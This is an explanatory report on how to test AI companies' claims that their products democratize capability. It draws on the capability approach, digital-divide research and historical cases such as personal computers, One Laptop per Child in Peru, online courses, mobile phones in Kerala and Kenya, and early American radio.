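# How to assess AI developers' claims that their technology democratizes capability

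## What do AI developers mean by democratizing capability?

In technology, to democratize something usually means to make it available to many people when only a few had it before. Writers have used the word about printing presses and 3D printers, and AI developers have used it about their own products for about a decade. In this report, a democratization claim is a statement that a technology spreads an ability, benefit or power to many people who lacked it. Capability means what a person can actually do or achieve, given their tools, skills and circumstances, while model capability means what an AI system can do.

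AI companies promise different things when they talk about democratization. In 2016 Microsoft's *Democratizing AI* set out a plan to take AI "from the ivory towers and make it accessible for all", mainly by building AI features into its applications and selling computing power over the internet. Stability AI, a start-up, had the motto "AI by the people, for the people", as the governance researcher Elizabeth Seger records in *What Do We Mean When We Talk About “AI Democratisation”?*. Its chief executive at the time, Emad Mostaque, wanted people everywhere to build the technology for themselves. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was concerned with who benefits financially. In a 2021 interview quoted in *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023), he said AI would have failed if most of its value went to "a handful of companies" on the American West Coast. Assessing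 these claims requires different evidence, since the first is about who can use AI, the second about who builds it, and the third about who receives its value.

### Models, weights and servers

The differences depend partly on how a developer releases its technology. An AI model is a computer program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training the program on data. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can download it, run it on their own hardware and alter it. Most developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, instead keep the weights on their own servers. Customers send requests over the internet, either by typing into a chat page or through an API, which lets other software send them.

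Stability AI published the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in August 2022, and Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022) noted that most recent consumer hardware could run it. By contrast, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, thinks it makes no sense for people to run their own models at home, according to Tangermann's *Sam Altman Absolutely Hates the Idea of People Running Their Own AI* (2026).

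Releasing a model's weights and offering access through the company's servers can both reach many people, but they divide control differently. Someone who has downloaded the weights can keep using the model after the company raises its prices or closes. A customer who relies on the company's servers lacks that independence but doesn't need a powerful computer, and the company can cut off people who use the model to do harm. There are also intermediate arrangements, such as giving the weights only to approved researchers. Seger and colleagues warn against judging these by their stated intent. Meta restricted the weights of its language model LLaMA to academics and others it approved case by case, but Seger and colleagues report that the weights leaked to the public a week later.

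### Four meanings of the word

To bring some order to these promises, Seger and colleagues separated four things that AI companies mean by democratization. (One of the five authors worked at Google DeepMind, the others at research institutes and a non-profit.)

Use democratization means that more people use AI. Microsoft's 2016 plan is an example. A company can pursue it by lowering prices or designing interfaces that people can use without training. In some regions it also depends on better internet connections, which no AI company controls alone. There can still be a good deal of inequality among users, since companies generally charge for their more powerful tools.

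Development democratization means that more people take part in building AI. The French government and the start-up Hugging Face supported a project in which more than 1,000 volunteers around the world spent a year developing BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. Publishing a model's weights also lets more people take part, because outsiders can adapt the model for purposes its makers had not considered. Other tools let people without programming experience build their own models.

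Profit democratization means that more people share in the money AI earns. This could happen through taxes or through a voluntary commitment such as the proposed Windfall Clause, under which a company would bind itself to give away part of its profits in any year when they exceeded a very large threshold, such as 1 percent of the world's economic output. In her own essay, Seger calls this category "benefits", but a company can also say that it shares the benefits of AI when it sells a useful product cheaply and keeps all the profit. Puri (2026), in *After Spending Billions on AI, Microsoft Wants to Commoditize It*, reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called in June 2026 for a more equitable distribution of AI's benefits, which could mean either sharing profits or selling useful products cheaply.

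Governance democratization means that more people have a say in who may use AI, what developers may build and who gets the proceeds. Altman has written that he wants the "governance of AGI" to be widely shared. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical system with the full range of human mental abilities. Possible methods of sharing governance include legislation, public hearings and citizens' assemblies, in which a randomly chosen, representative group hears from experts, deliberates and makes recommendations.

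These aims can support one another or conflict. For example, an AI tool that helps discover medicines might be of little use to most people outside pharmaceutical research, but someone could use it to discover poisons. If the public, after a fair debate, votes to license the tool only to qualified laboratories, the vote advances governance democratization because the people affected made the decision, but it reduces use democratization because most of them are no longer allowed to use the tool. They may still benefit if the laboratories' medicines reach everyone who needs them. Democracies impose restrictions like this quite often, and Seger gives speed limits and controls on medication as examples.

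Stability AI's release let more people use and develop the technology, but it is much less clear that it gave more people a say in governing it. Mostaque defended publishing the weights as a way to keep a "centralised, unelected entity" from controlling a powerful technology. Yet a single company decided on everyone's behalf to publish a program that can also make damaging fake pictures of real people.

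Seger and colleagues conclude from conflicts of this kind that governance comes first. In their view, wider use is good only where it matches the interests and values of the people it affects, and democratic decision-making is the way to find out whether it does. They would prefer companies to say "broad accessibility" when they mean "available to everyone". The looser sense of "democratize" is nonetheless well established, as the 3D printer example shows, and a company that uses it need not be trying to mislead anyone. But saying "broad accessibility" would let such a company make the same factual claim without suggesting that the public had any part in the decision.

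The list of four is also incomplete. In July 2026, Altman renewed a pitch for "democratic AI" in which democracies compete with authoritarian states, according to *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* (Stan, 2026). This is a claim about which countries lead, and a democratic country could lead while a few of its companies kept the technology, the profits and the decisions to themselves.

### How researchers use the word

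The technical literature is similarly vague. In *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2024) examined papers on natural language processing (NLP, the computer processing of human language) and machine learning (ML). The papers came from the main archive of computational linguistics and three leading machine-learning conferences, up to November 24, 2023. The researchers used software to extract every sentence containing the letters "democra", excluding "democrats", which gave 4,203 sentences. They then removed the names of political parties, sample tweets and other incidental uses, leaving 916 excerpts from 506 papers.

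Two of the researchers labeled the excerpts by theme. They agreed almost perfectly on the explicit themes, scoring 0.973 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Democratization was the most common theme, appearing in 213 papers. The next most common, things that democracy needs or benefits from, appeared in 67. Papers that spoke of democratization overwhelmingly associated it with access, ease of use and lower cost, while those that discussed democracy in other contexts tended to associate it with deliberation, debate and diversity.

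One researcher then went through the 213 papers to note what each aimed to democratize, how, and to what end. Of these, 59 percent contained no explanation of what would bring democratization about, and 75 percent stated no goal. Because an excerpt might miss an explanation elsewhere in a paper, the team also read 30 papers in full. None considered exactly what it was democratizing or included a plan for doing so.

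The study covers researchers, not company publicists, and Subramonian and colleagues acknowledge that searching for one string of letters misses authors who discuss the same ideas in other words. The study still gives a sensible default for reading a company's claim. Unless the company explains otherwise, "democratize" probably means that more people can get access to something, and the reader should not assume that anyone has worked out what those people will be able to do with it.

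### From having a tool to being able to do something

Economists have long studied the gap between obtaining a thing and being able to do something with it. Amartya Sen (1983) explained it with a bicycle in *Poor, Relatively Speaking*, a lecture on how to define poverty. A bicycle is a commodity, something a person can own. Its relevant characteristic is that it provides transport. Transport gives the owner the capability to move about in ways that would be impossible without the bicycle. Moving about may in turn give the owner pleasure, which economists call utility.

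Sen argued that capability is the stage in this sequence closest to a person's standard of living. Ownership is the wrong measure because a person with a disability may own a bicycle but be unable to ride it. Pleasure is also the wrong measure, because a cheerful person who cannot get around may be happier than a rich person who grumbles, yet not live better in material terms.

Later writers use the term "conversion factors" for the conditions that determine how much a person gets out of a resource. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) sorts them into three groups. For a bicycle, personal factors include a person's physical condition and whether they ever learned to ride, social factors include customs that keep women from cycling, and environmental factors include the state of the roads.

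The scheme applies to AI fairly easily. Seger and colleagues suggest that chatbots may help people with little schooling to put complaints into formal language. For example, a tenant who wants a landlord to fix the heating could have a chatbot draft a formal letter. Drafting the letter is a model capability. The tenant's capability is getting the heating fixed, which depends on more than the draft. The tenant has to notice if the letter cites a law that does not apply, which is a personal factor. The tenant also needs a working internet connection and a court or housing office that takes tenants' complaints seriously. A company can improve the draft considerably without changing any of these conditions.

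Sen also argued that people can need more to do the same thing as their neighbors acquire more. Where most families own cars, public transport may be poor, and a family without a car may find it harder to get around than it would in a poorer country. Something similar might happen with AI. If housing offices came to expect a polished legal letter from every tenant, tenants would need the chatbot to get the same hearing that a handwritten note used to get them. More tenants would use it, but none would be able to do more than before.

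### Access, use and outcomes

Researchers who study inequality on the internet arrived at a similar distinction through more empirical work. The systematic review *Determinants of Internet skills, use and outcomes* describes how the field came to separate three levels of the digital divide: access to the technology, skill and use, and the tangible outcomes people get from using it.

Access is the most familiar level and the easiest to measure, though it involves more than an internet connection. *The first-level digital divide shifts from inequalities in physical access*, a survey of a representative Dutch sample, found that people in one of the world's richest countries still differed in the devices they had and in whether they could afford the continuing costs of hardware, software and subscriptions. For AI, the equivalent question is whether a person can obtain and afford a given system,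 and which version of it.

Studies of people who were already online drew attention to skill and use. Hargittai (2002), in *Second-Level Digital Divide*, gave search tasks to a random sample of internet users from one suburban county in the United States. Although they all had access, they differed considerably in whether they could find what she asked for and how long it took. Older people tended to do worse and experienced users better, while gender explained little of the difference.

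In *The third-level digital divide*, van Deursen and Helsper (2015) asked a representative sample of the Dutch population what they had gained from being online. People of higher social status benefited more in several important areas of life. The difference was in what they achieved online, not in how extensively they used the internet. Van Deursen and Helsper called their measures a first step, and a survey of this kind cannot show that the internet itself caused the gap, since people with money and contacts may get better results from almost any tool. But the finding is a clear reason not to treat equal use as evidence of equal benefit.

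Research on AI has begun to follow the same path, and so far it mostly covers skills and use rather than outcomes. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), a study of Italian-speaking adults, found that gender, age, education and income influenced who used chatbots. Among users, these characteristics had a less consistent influence, and people with more training and skill tended to use chatbots more purposefully and productively. Half of the users had received no training in AI. The study only sketches what outcomes might follow. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) points to an older pattern in which better-off people spent more of their time online on productive activities such as email and news, while others spent more on entertainment. The paper treats it as an open question whether AI use will divide in the same way.

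Assessing a claim about capability requires evidence about outcomes as well as figures on access and use. Suppose the number of tenants who write to their landlords with a chatbot's help doubles in a year. More of them might get their heating fixed. Landlords might instead learn to ignore letters that all sound alike, so that nothing changes. Or tenants with more schooling might get more repairs while the rest get none. The company's user figures would be the same in all three cases.

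The evidence expected of a company should depend on what it claimed. Microsoft's phrase "accessible for all" is a claim about access, so figures on price and availability could largely settle it. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* goes further with the phrase "empowering billions of people to create stunning art". This is a claim about what people can do, so download counts would not settle it. A company might reasonably object to a standard that required proof of outcomes whatever the company had claimed, since outcomes also depend on schools, courts and roads. The objection is weaker when the standard is matched to the claim.

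Capability is also hard to measure because it covers what people could do if they chose, while most data record what they did. Someone who can write a good complaint but has no reason to complain will not appear in a housing office's records. Setting people a task, as Hargittai did, partly solves this problem by showing what they can do when they try. Finding out whether a real landlord would have answered the complaint requires data from outside the experiment.

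### Turning a slogan into a testable claim

A democratization claim becomes testable when someone specifies which ability it covers, for whom, compared with whom, by when, and how it will be measured. The table does this for one example, the phrase about billions of people and stunning art. The right-hand column gives one possible reading, which Stability AI did not commit to.

| Blank | In the slogan | A testable version |
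|---|---|---|
| Which ability? | Creating "stunning art" | Making an illustration that meets a written brief |
| For whom? | "Billions of people" | Adults with no training in art |
| Compared with whom? | Not stated | Trained illustrators, with both groups working once with the system and once without it |
| By when? | Not stated | August 2027, five years after the public release |
| Measured how? | Not stated | Scores from judges who do not know who made each picture |

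The comparison is the part of the claim that companies can most easily leave out, and it affects the result more than any other part. If untrained people make better pictures with the system than without it, they have gained an ability. If trained illustrators gain twice as much from the same system, the gap between the groups has grown, and a company that speaks of taking something out of the hands of a few has so far been wrong about that. Both can be true at once, so a test needs both comparisons. The claim also needs a date, because without one its defenders can always reply that the effect is still to come.

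The last blank calls for an indicator, which is a measurable quantity with a stated data source that would come out differently if the claim were false. The judges' scores meet this condition. If the gap between untrained and trained people were as wide with the system as without it, the claim that the system spreads the ability would be false for this task. The scores can't show whether the word "billions" is accurate, so checking that part would also require a survey of how many untrained adults can obtain the system and do use it.

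## Did personal computers, phones and online courses spread capability as promised?

Inventors, campaigners and companies made similar promises about personal computers, cheap laptops, online courses and mobile phones, and enough time has passed to check the results. In most cases the technology reached many people, but those who gained most tended to have more money or education already. The clearest exceptions are two uses of mobile phones, by fishers in the Indian state of Kerala and by families sending money in Kenya.

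### Personal computers

In the early 1970s most computers belonged to large organizations, and a small number of specialists controlled what everyone else could do with them. Ted Nelson, a self-described "computer fan", objected to this in his self-published book *Computer Lib* (1974). He compared the specialists to a priesthood and wrote that he wanted "to see computers useful to individuals". The book's slogan was "Computer power to the people!", according to Whiki's *Nelson 1974*, a page of reading notes.

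Nelson thought everybody should understand computers, not just use them. He expected people who understood them to complain about badly designed systems, politely at first and later perhaps with sit-ins. In Seger and colleagues' terms, this was partly a call for governance democratization. It also required effort from the public, because owning a computer would not by itself teach anyone how to criticize one.

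By the early 1980s other enthusiasts expected the benefits to arrive more or less automatically. J.C.R. Licklider, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought a network of home computers would turn election campaigns into months-long exchanges between candidates and voters. Langdon Winner, a political theorist, called this way of thinking "mythinformation", which he defined in *Mythinformation in the high-tech era* (1984) as an "almost religious conviction" that the spread of computers and electronic information would automatically make the world better.

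Winner traced the conviction to four assumptions: that people lack information, that information is knowledge, that knowledge is power, and that more access to information makes a society more democratic and more equal. He thought all four were wrong or badly incomplete. A new library does little for people who can't read well enough to use it. People can also understand a problem perfectly and still be unable to act on it. And democracy depends on citizens having a recognized right to govern themselves, which more information can't create.

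Winner's most important objection was about relative advantage, because ordinary people were getting small computers while governments and multinational companies were getting large ones and the staff to run them. He wrote that owning a personal computer no more makes someone a match for the National Security Agency than flying a hang glider makes them a match for the US Air Force. He cited research in which powerful groups had adapted computers to keep control, though most of his essay is reasoning about what was likely to happen. He also granted that a computerized society could become more equal if people deliberately worked toward that, which puts him closer to Nelson than his tone suggests.

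Personal computers did spread to most American households. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Computer and Internet Use in the United States* reports that 8 percent of households had one in 1984. InternetNews' *Computer, Net Access Standard for Many Americans* put the share at 42 percent in December 1998 and 51 percent in August 2000. By 2015 it was 79 percent. A different survey found 89 percent a year later, but much of that increase probably comes from the change of survey. A promise that most households would own a computer would have failed if the deadline was 1990 and barely succeeded if it was the end of 2000. These figures measure only access, and in 1984, 59 percent of the adults who used a computer at home said they were still learning how.

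### The pay premium for computer users

Economists looked at pay to find out whether people gained from using computers. In *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*, a 1991 working paper that became a much-cited article in 1993, Krueger used large American surveys from October 1984 and October 1989. Between the two surveys, the share of workers who used a computer on the job rose from 24.6 to 37.4 percent. In 1989 these workers earned 38 percent more per hour than the rest, but much of the difference came from their education, experience and other characteristics. After adjusting for these in several ways, Krueger concluded that computer users earned roughly 10 to 15 percent more than otherwise similar workers.

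Educated workers were much more likely to use computers at work. Between 1984 and 1989, the share who did so rose from 19.3 to 29.3 percent among people whose education ended with high school, and from 41.6 to 58.2 percent among college graduates. The gap between the two rates therefore grew from 22 to 29 percentage points, while the ratio fell slightly, from about 2.2 to 2.0. Someone could use correct figures to argue either that the divide was closing, by citing the ratio, or that it was widening, by citing the gap. Krueger estimated that the spread of computers explained between one-third and one-half of the increase in the financial return to education during the 1980s.

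Employers may have given computers to people who were already better paid. DiNardo and Pischke (1996) examined this possibility in *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited*, using three German surveys of slightly under 30,000 workers each that also asked about many other tools. Using Krueger's methods, they found a similar premium for computers. They also found that people who used pens or pencils at work earned 11 to 13 percent more than those who did not, telephone users earned 12 to 14 percent more, and people who worked sitting down earned about 10 percent more. Users of hammers, paintbrushes and other simple hand tools earned about 10 percent less. It is hard to believe that giving workers pencils raises their pay by a tenth. Pencil use is a sign of an office job and of the skills needed to get one, and computer use could be the same kind of sign.

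Krueger had anticipated part of this objection. He reasoned that if ability explained the premium, it should have shrunk as employers extended computers to less able workers, yet it rose slightly. DiNardo and Pischke replied that personal computers may have spread upward, from specialists to highly paid managers, and that pay for skill of every kind was rising in the 1980s. They also cited French research that followed the same workers over time. It found that computer users earned about 7 percent more than other workers, but that a worker's pay rose by less than 1 percent when he or she started using a computer. DiNardo and Pischke argued that comparing users with non-users could not establish that computers affected pay, though they did not claim to have shown that there was no effect.

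Later work gave Krueger some support. Spitz-Oener (2007), in *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited*, repeated the analysis on a newer wave of the German survey, from 1998 and 1999, and found that the computer premium remained but the pencil premium had vanished. Computer users' jobs, unlike pencil users' jobs, had shifted toward analysis and dealing with people. She suggested that employers were paying for those tasks, but called this explanation speculative. Oosterbeek and Ponce found that workers in urban Ecuador gained about 10 percent in pay on average when they started using a computer and nothing when they started using desk materials.

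Researchers also disagree about how much of the overall growth in pay inequality computers can explain. A study by David Autor, Lawrence Katz and Krueger, summarized in the NBER's *How Has Computer Use Changed the Labor Market?*, attributed as much as 30 to 50 percent of the extra growth in demand for skilled workers since 1970 to computers. *Computers and the Wage Structure* argues against this that most of the growth in American inequality after 1979 happened in the early 1980s, too early for computers to have been the main cause.

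This dispute matters less for judging the promise that computers would be an equalizer than it does for labor economics. Either the premium was real and college graduates were the most likely to receive it, or it was an illusion and using a computer did little for anyone's pay. People may still have benefited in ways that wages do not capture.

An experiment can separate the effect of owning a computer from the traits of people who own one. Fairlie and Bahr (2018), in *The effects of computers and acquired skills on earnings, employment and college*, followed 286 students on financial aid who entered a Californian community college in 2006. A lottery gave 141 of them a free refurbished computer. Among students who answered a survey about two years later, two-thirds of the winners rated their computer skills as high, compared with half of the others. Yet state earnings records for the next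 seven years showed no effect on pay.

The sample was small enough that the study could have missed a moderate effect. Twenty-nine percent of the students already owned a computer, but excluding them did not change the result. Fairlie and Bahr also analyzed ordinary survey data, in which people with home computers earned much more than people without them. The contrast between the two results suggests that at least some of that gap in earnings comes from differences between people who buy computers and people who don't.

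### One Laptop per Child

The most ambitious attempt to give computers to people who lacked them was One Laptop per Child, a nonprofit that members of the MIT Media Lab founded to make a $100 laptop for schoolchildren in poor countries. Its chairman, Nicholas Negroponte, told the Carnegie Council in 2005 that it was "really an education project; not a laptop project". He spoke of making as many as 200 million machines in the second year, when the world produced slightly under 50 million laptops a year. In its mission statement, the organization promised that children with its laptops would "get engaged in their own education" and become connected "to a brighter future".

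Governments ended up paying close to $200 for each laptop. Negroponte had argued that the cost was manageable because even the poorest country spent about $200 a year on each child's education. *Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarrarán et al., 2012) gives a figure of $48 a year per primary pupil in low-income countries, so one laptop would cost about as much as four years of schooling.

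Peru bought about 902,000 laptops, more than any other country. Cristia and colleagues worked with its government on a randomized trial in 319 poor rural primary schools, 209 of which received laptops. After about 15 months, the schools in the program had 1.18 computers per pupil and the comparison schools had 0.12. In the week before the survey, 82 percent of pupils in the program had used a computer at school and 42 percent had used one at home, compared with 26 and 4 percent of pupils in the comparison schools.

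The laptops' estimated effect on pupils' mathematics and language scores was 0.003 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread). This is practically zero, although the margin of error left room for an effect of up to about 0.11 in either direction. Attendance, time spent on homework and reading habits did not change either, even though each laptop held about 200 books and only about a quarter of pupils in comparison schools had more than five books at home.

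The trial found statistically weak signs of improvement on tests of reasoning, verbal fluency and processing speed. *Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarraran and colleagues, 2017), the journal article on the trial, called the evidence inconclusive.

Fifteen months may have been too short a test, since teachers need time to learn how to use a new tool. *Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) tracked 531 other rural schools for longer. The government had also assigned these schools at random to the program or a comparison group. By the end of 2009, nearly every pupil in the program schools had a laptop. The comparison schools later received some too, but by 2019 they averaged 0.4 per pupil.

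A study of Peru's One Laptop per Child program found no significant effect on test scores, finishing primary or secondary school, or enrolling in university. The study was large enough to exclude even fairly small benefits. *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2026), a summary for policymakers, rules out test-score gains above 0.05 standard deviations. The share of pupils who advanced to the next grade fell by 1 percentage point.

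An earlier draft, *Laptops in the Long-Run* (2024), reports that pupils did become more skilled with the program's own laptop, by 0.40 standard deviations, but their skill with ordinary computers improved only slightly and their internet skills did not improve. Teachers were more likely to have received training, but their digital skills were no better and they made little use of the laptops in class. Cristia and colleagues had already noted in the first trial that the laptops lacked software directly linked to mathematics and language, and that teachers had no clear instructions on which activities to use for which lessons.

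Hardly any of the schools in the first trial had internet access either, though the original plan had treated it as essential. The 2024 draft cites research in which Peruvian schools that got connected improved their test scores by 0.06 to 0.11 standard deviations after five years. That research was not a randomized trial, and an experiment that gave children in Lima laptops with internet access at home found no short-term academic gains. So the two Peruvian trials are strong evidence against providing laptops with little teaching or internet access, as the government did, but they do not show that computers can't help children learn.

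The anthropological evidence is consistent with this. Morgan Ames, who studied how children used the laptops, told Jenkins (2019), in *Interview with Morgan G. Ames on 'The Charisma Machine'*, that almost none of the children cared about the organization's vision or its educational software. Those who used the laptops at all used them for their own interests. A child who records music on a laptop gains an ability, but education ministries were paying for a different one.

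Ames has also tried to explain why the promise survived such results. In *Charismatic Technology*, she argues that some technologies have a charisma that keeps people loyal to them, and she places the laptop among a century of machines with the same appeal. *The Charisma Machine* (Ames, 2019) follows the project from its announcement onward. The laptop's best-known feature, a hand crank for power, never materialized, but the project continued to appeal to many people because it claimed to offer educational opportunity, and similar hopes still motivate other projects.

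An organization can also keep a promise alive by changing what counts as fulfilling it. In Xconomy's *One Laptop Per Child CEO*, an interviewer asked the chief executive, Rodrigo Arboleda, how the 2.5 million laptops distributed by then compared with the original goal of one for each child. Arboleda answered that the goal was on track because other manufacturers now made such devices too. Cheap computers did become common, but his answer replaces a promise about children's education with one about the supply of hardware, which no test score could disprove.

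### Free online courses

In 2012 Harvard and MIT founded edX, a website offering free university courses, called massive open online courses (MOOCs), to anyone with an internet connection. Anant Agarwal, who ran edX, wrote in 2013 that MOOCs made education "borderless, gender-blind, race-blind, class-blind and bank account-blind".

The courses were open to rich and poor alike. In *Democratizing Education?*, John Hansen and Justin Reich (2015) matched the addresses of American participants in 68 Harvard and MIT courses, offered between 2012 and 2014, with census data on their neighborhoods. Participants tended to live in richer and better-educated neighborhoods than the average American. Among those who registered, people with more social and economic resources were also more likely to earn a certificate. The differences were largest among teenagers and young adults, for whom a free course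 might have mattered most. Teenagers with a college-educated parent had nearly twice the odds of finishing as other teenagers.

These patterns don't prove that the courses made anyone worse off. Someone from a poor neighborhood who completed a Harvard course gained something previously out of reach. But the comparison between groups is evidence against Agarwal's promise, because a free course can add more to the education of people who are already well educated.

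Results did not improve as the courses matured. In *The MOOC Pivot* (2019), Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente analyzed all the courses that Harvard and MIT ran on edX from 2012 to 2018, which had 5.6 million learners. In the final year, only about 3 percent of participants completed their course. Defenders of online courses point out that many people sign up to look around and never intend to finish, and completion was 46 percent among those who had paid for a certificate. But that does not explain why participation grew almost entirely in the world's most affluent countries. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente concluded that the courses mainly served people who were already within reach of higher education.

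Communication researchers Phillip Tichenor, George Donohue and Clarice Olien had described a similar pattern more than 40 years earlier in *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge* (1970). Their knowledge-gap hypothesis holds that when mass media bring more information into a society, people of higher social and economic status tend to absorb it faster, so the gap in knowledge grows even though everyone may be learning.

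The three researchers offered several reasons. Educated people generally read better, know more about a subject already, and have more acquaintances who discuss it. They also seek out such information more often, and newspapers were written largely for them. The researchers' evidence included opinion polls from 1949 to 1965 that asked Americans whether humans would reach the Moon. The share who said yes rose at every level of education, but fastest among people who had been to college.

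The hypothesis has limits. The researchers who proposed it applied it mainly to public affairs and science news, and they expected gaps to stop growing where there was little more to learn. In a 1975 follow-up, they found that gaps tended to be smaller when an issue caused conflict in a community and nearly everyone had a reason to care about it. A new source of information therefore need not always favor the educated. It is least likely to do so when people of every background want the information and can easily absorb all of it.

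### Phones in Kerala and mobile money in Kenya

Sardine fishers on the coast of Kerala sold their catch at beach markets early in the morning, but while at sea they could not find out what buyers elsewhere were paying. On some days, fishers threw away excess fish at one beach while buyers a few miles along the coast went without.

*The Digital Provide* (Jensen 2007) studies fishers on the coast of Kerala, India, where mobile phone coverage reached three regions at different times between 1997 and 2001, making it possible to compare places with and without it. Once fishers could call ahead from their boats, they began selling where the price was best. Prices on different beaches moved much closer together, and waste, previously 5 to 8 percent of the catch, practically disappeared. Fishers' profits rose by about 8 percent on average, and the price consumers paid, whether or not they had a phone,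 fell by about 4 percent.

Janaki Srinivasan and Jenna Burrell later did fieldwork among fishers in Kerala and challenged how others had used Jensen's study. In *Revisiting the Fishers of Kerala, India* (2013), they reported that fishing and selling worked differently along different parts of the coast, and that fishers valued their phones for many purposes besides checking prices. Fishers who owed money to the agent on their home beach also weren't free to sell elsewhere for a better price. These findings don't overturn Jensen's measurements for the markets he studied, but they are a good reason not to expect the same result wherever phones arrive.

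The phone company Safaricom made an unusually modest promise when it introduced M-Pesa, a service for moving money by phone, in Kenya in 2007. Its slogan was "Send Money Home". A customer hands cash to a local agent, often a shopkeeper, and sends the amount by text message. The recipient collects cash from another agent. The service works on the most basic phones and does not require a bank account. Before M-Pesa, many Kenyans working in cities had relied on bus drivers and friends to carry cash to relatives they supported in the countryside.

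Tavneet Suri and William Jack (2016), in *The Long-Run Poverty and Gender Impacts of Mobile Money*, estimated how M-Pesa, a mobile money service, affected living standards in Kenya. They surveyed households repeatedly between 2008 and 2014 and compared those that saw many M-Pesa agents open nearby with those that saw few. They concluded that M-Pesa had lifted about 194,000 households, or 2 percent of Kenyan households, out of poverty. The effects were larger for households headed by women, and Suri and Jack estimated that M-Pesa had led about 185,000 women to move from farming into business or retail.

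Safaricom did not assign its agents to places at random. If they tended to open where the local economy was about to improve anyway, the estimate is too high. It is still much better evidence than a count of users, because it measures changes in households' consumption and work. The case also shows that a technology can benefit many people without giving them control over it. Safaricom charged fees for the transfers and decided how the service worked, so in Seger and colleagues' terms this was use democratization without much sharing of profits or decisions.

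### Conditions for success

Three conditions seem to separate the phone cases from the others. The technology removed the specific obstacle holding people back, it took little skill to use, and it made easier something people were already trying to do.

| Case | What the technology removed | What people still needed | Were they already trying to do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computers at work | The high cost of computing | A job that used one, and often a college education | Employers were |
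| One Laptop per Child | The lack of a computer | Teaching, suitable software and a connection | Children had other uses in mind |
| Free online courses | Tuition fees and travel | Preparation, free time and persistence | Yes, but mostly people with more education |
| Phones in Kerala | Ignorance of prices on other beaches | Freedom to choose a buyer | Yes |
| Mobile money in Kenya | Slow and risky ways of sending cash | A basic phone and a nearby agent | Yes |

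These conditions come from a handful of cases whose outcomes were already known, so they work better as questions than as a rule. Probably the most useful question is whether the technology removes the main obstacle. Negroponte believed that poor children mainly lacked a computer. If he had been right, the extra laptops should have had some effect on learning. In Kerala, not knowing the price did keep fishers with full boats from willing buyers, at least where no debt stood in the way.

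Whether a device narrows gaps in capability also depends on the task. Suri and Jack measured the effect of one service on a phone that has many uses, and there is no reason to think that phones narrowed every gap between rich and poor Kenyans. Once a farmer can send money by phone, a banker with the same phone can't do it much better. Writing software or following a university course leaves much more room for educated people to do better than others.

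An AI chatbot can be used for both kinds of task. It responds to ordinary language, so starting to use it takes little skill, and in this respect it is more like mobile money than the computers of 1984. Judging its answers can take much more skill. The chatbot may also leave the real obstacle in place. A tenant whose landlord ignores formal letters is like a fisher who knows the best price on the coast but owes money to the agent at home.

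## Did radio, the web and online platforms give everyone a voice as promised?

Enthusiasts for radio, the web and online platforms promised ordinary people a voice in public life. A voice is harder to provide than a laptop or a free course, because a speaker needs listeners and nobody has time to listen to everyone. The web and its platforms let far more people publish, but a small share of them reached most of the audience. Listeners and readers generally gained more than speakers did.

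### The promise before radio

People made similar claims about electricity before radio. Carey and Quirk (1970), in *The Mythos of the Electronic Revolution*, criticized the recurring belief that electrical technology would spread power more widely. A later version of their essay, in Carey's *Communication as Culture* (2009), traces the belief to the nineteenth century. Steam engines had concentrated industry in large factories, and reformers thought electricity would reverse this because power lines could reach small workshops and villages. Gifford Pinchot, the governor of Pennsylvania, hoped it would restore country life and small communities. According to Carey and Quirk, the electricity companies benefited most, and their publicists used the reformers' language so effectively that even the *New Republic*, a progressive magazine, was reluctant to criticize them.

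Carey and Quirk also expected electronic media to centralize power. They took their reasoning from Harold Innis, a Canadian economic historian, who argued that when messages travel faster and farther, a government or company can run a larger territory from one place. Modern media, they wrote, "widen the range of reception while narrowing the range of distribution", so more people listen but few can answer.

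Carey and Quirk's claim is too sweeping as a general law. The telephone, for example, is electronic, yet everyone who has one can speak as well as listen. Carey and Quirk also chose examples that illustrate their argument rather than test it. But the history of American radio is good evidence for their view that only politics can control the effects of a technology.

### Radio

In the 1910s, American radio was largely a hobby for amateurs, who built sets that could transmit as well as receive and used them to talk to one another. A 1912 law required them to get licenses and confined them to short wavelengths, which most experts considered nearly useless, but thousands carried on.

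Broadcasting to the public took off after KDKA in Pittsburgh began regular programs in November 1920. By the end of 1922, the United States had more than 500 stations. Universities, churches, newspapers and department stores ran many of them, so for a few years a fairly wide range of organizations could speak to anyone with a receiver.

Early radio stations often interfered with one another. In 1926 a federal court ruled that the Radio Act of 1912 gave the government no power to decide which wavelengths stations used, and about 200 new stations went on the air within months. Congress responded with the Radio Act of 1927, which created the Federal Radio Commission to license stations according to the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". In 1928 the commission moved most stations to new frequencies. It reserved the best ones for powerful stations with expensive equipment and made many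 smaller stations take turns on shared frequencies. It also tended to favor commercial stations, reasoning that they served the general public while stations run by unions or churches served only their own followers.

Commercial networks were growing at the same time. NBC, founded in 1926, and CBS, founded in 1927, used telephone lines to send one program to stations across the country and sold advertising to pay for it. In *Telecommunications, Mass Media, and Democracy* (1993), Robert McChesney reports that the number of college stations fell from 95 in 1927 to fewer than half that in 1930. He estimates that by 1931 the two networks accounted for nearly 70 percent of American broadcasting, after allowing for stations' power and hours on the air. Yet the audience kept growing. The census found a radio in about 40 percent of households in 1930 and more than 80 percent in 1940.

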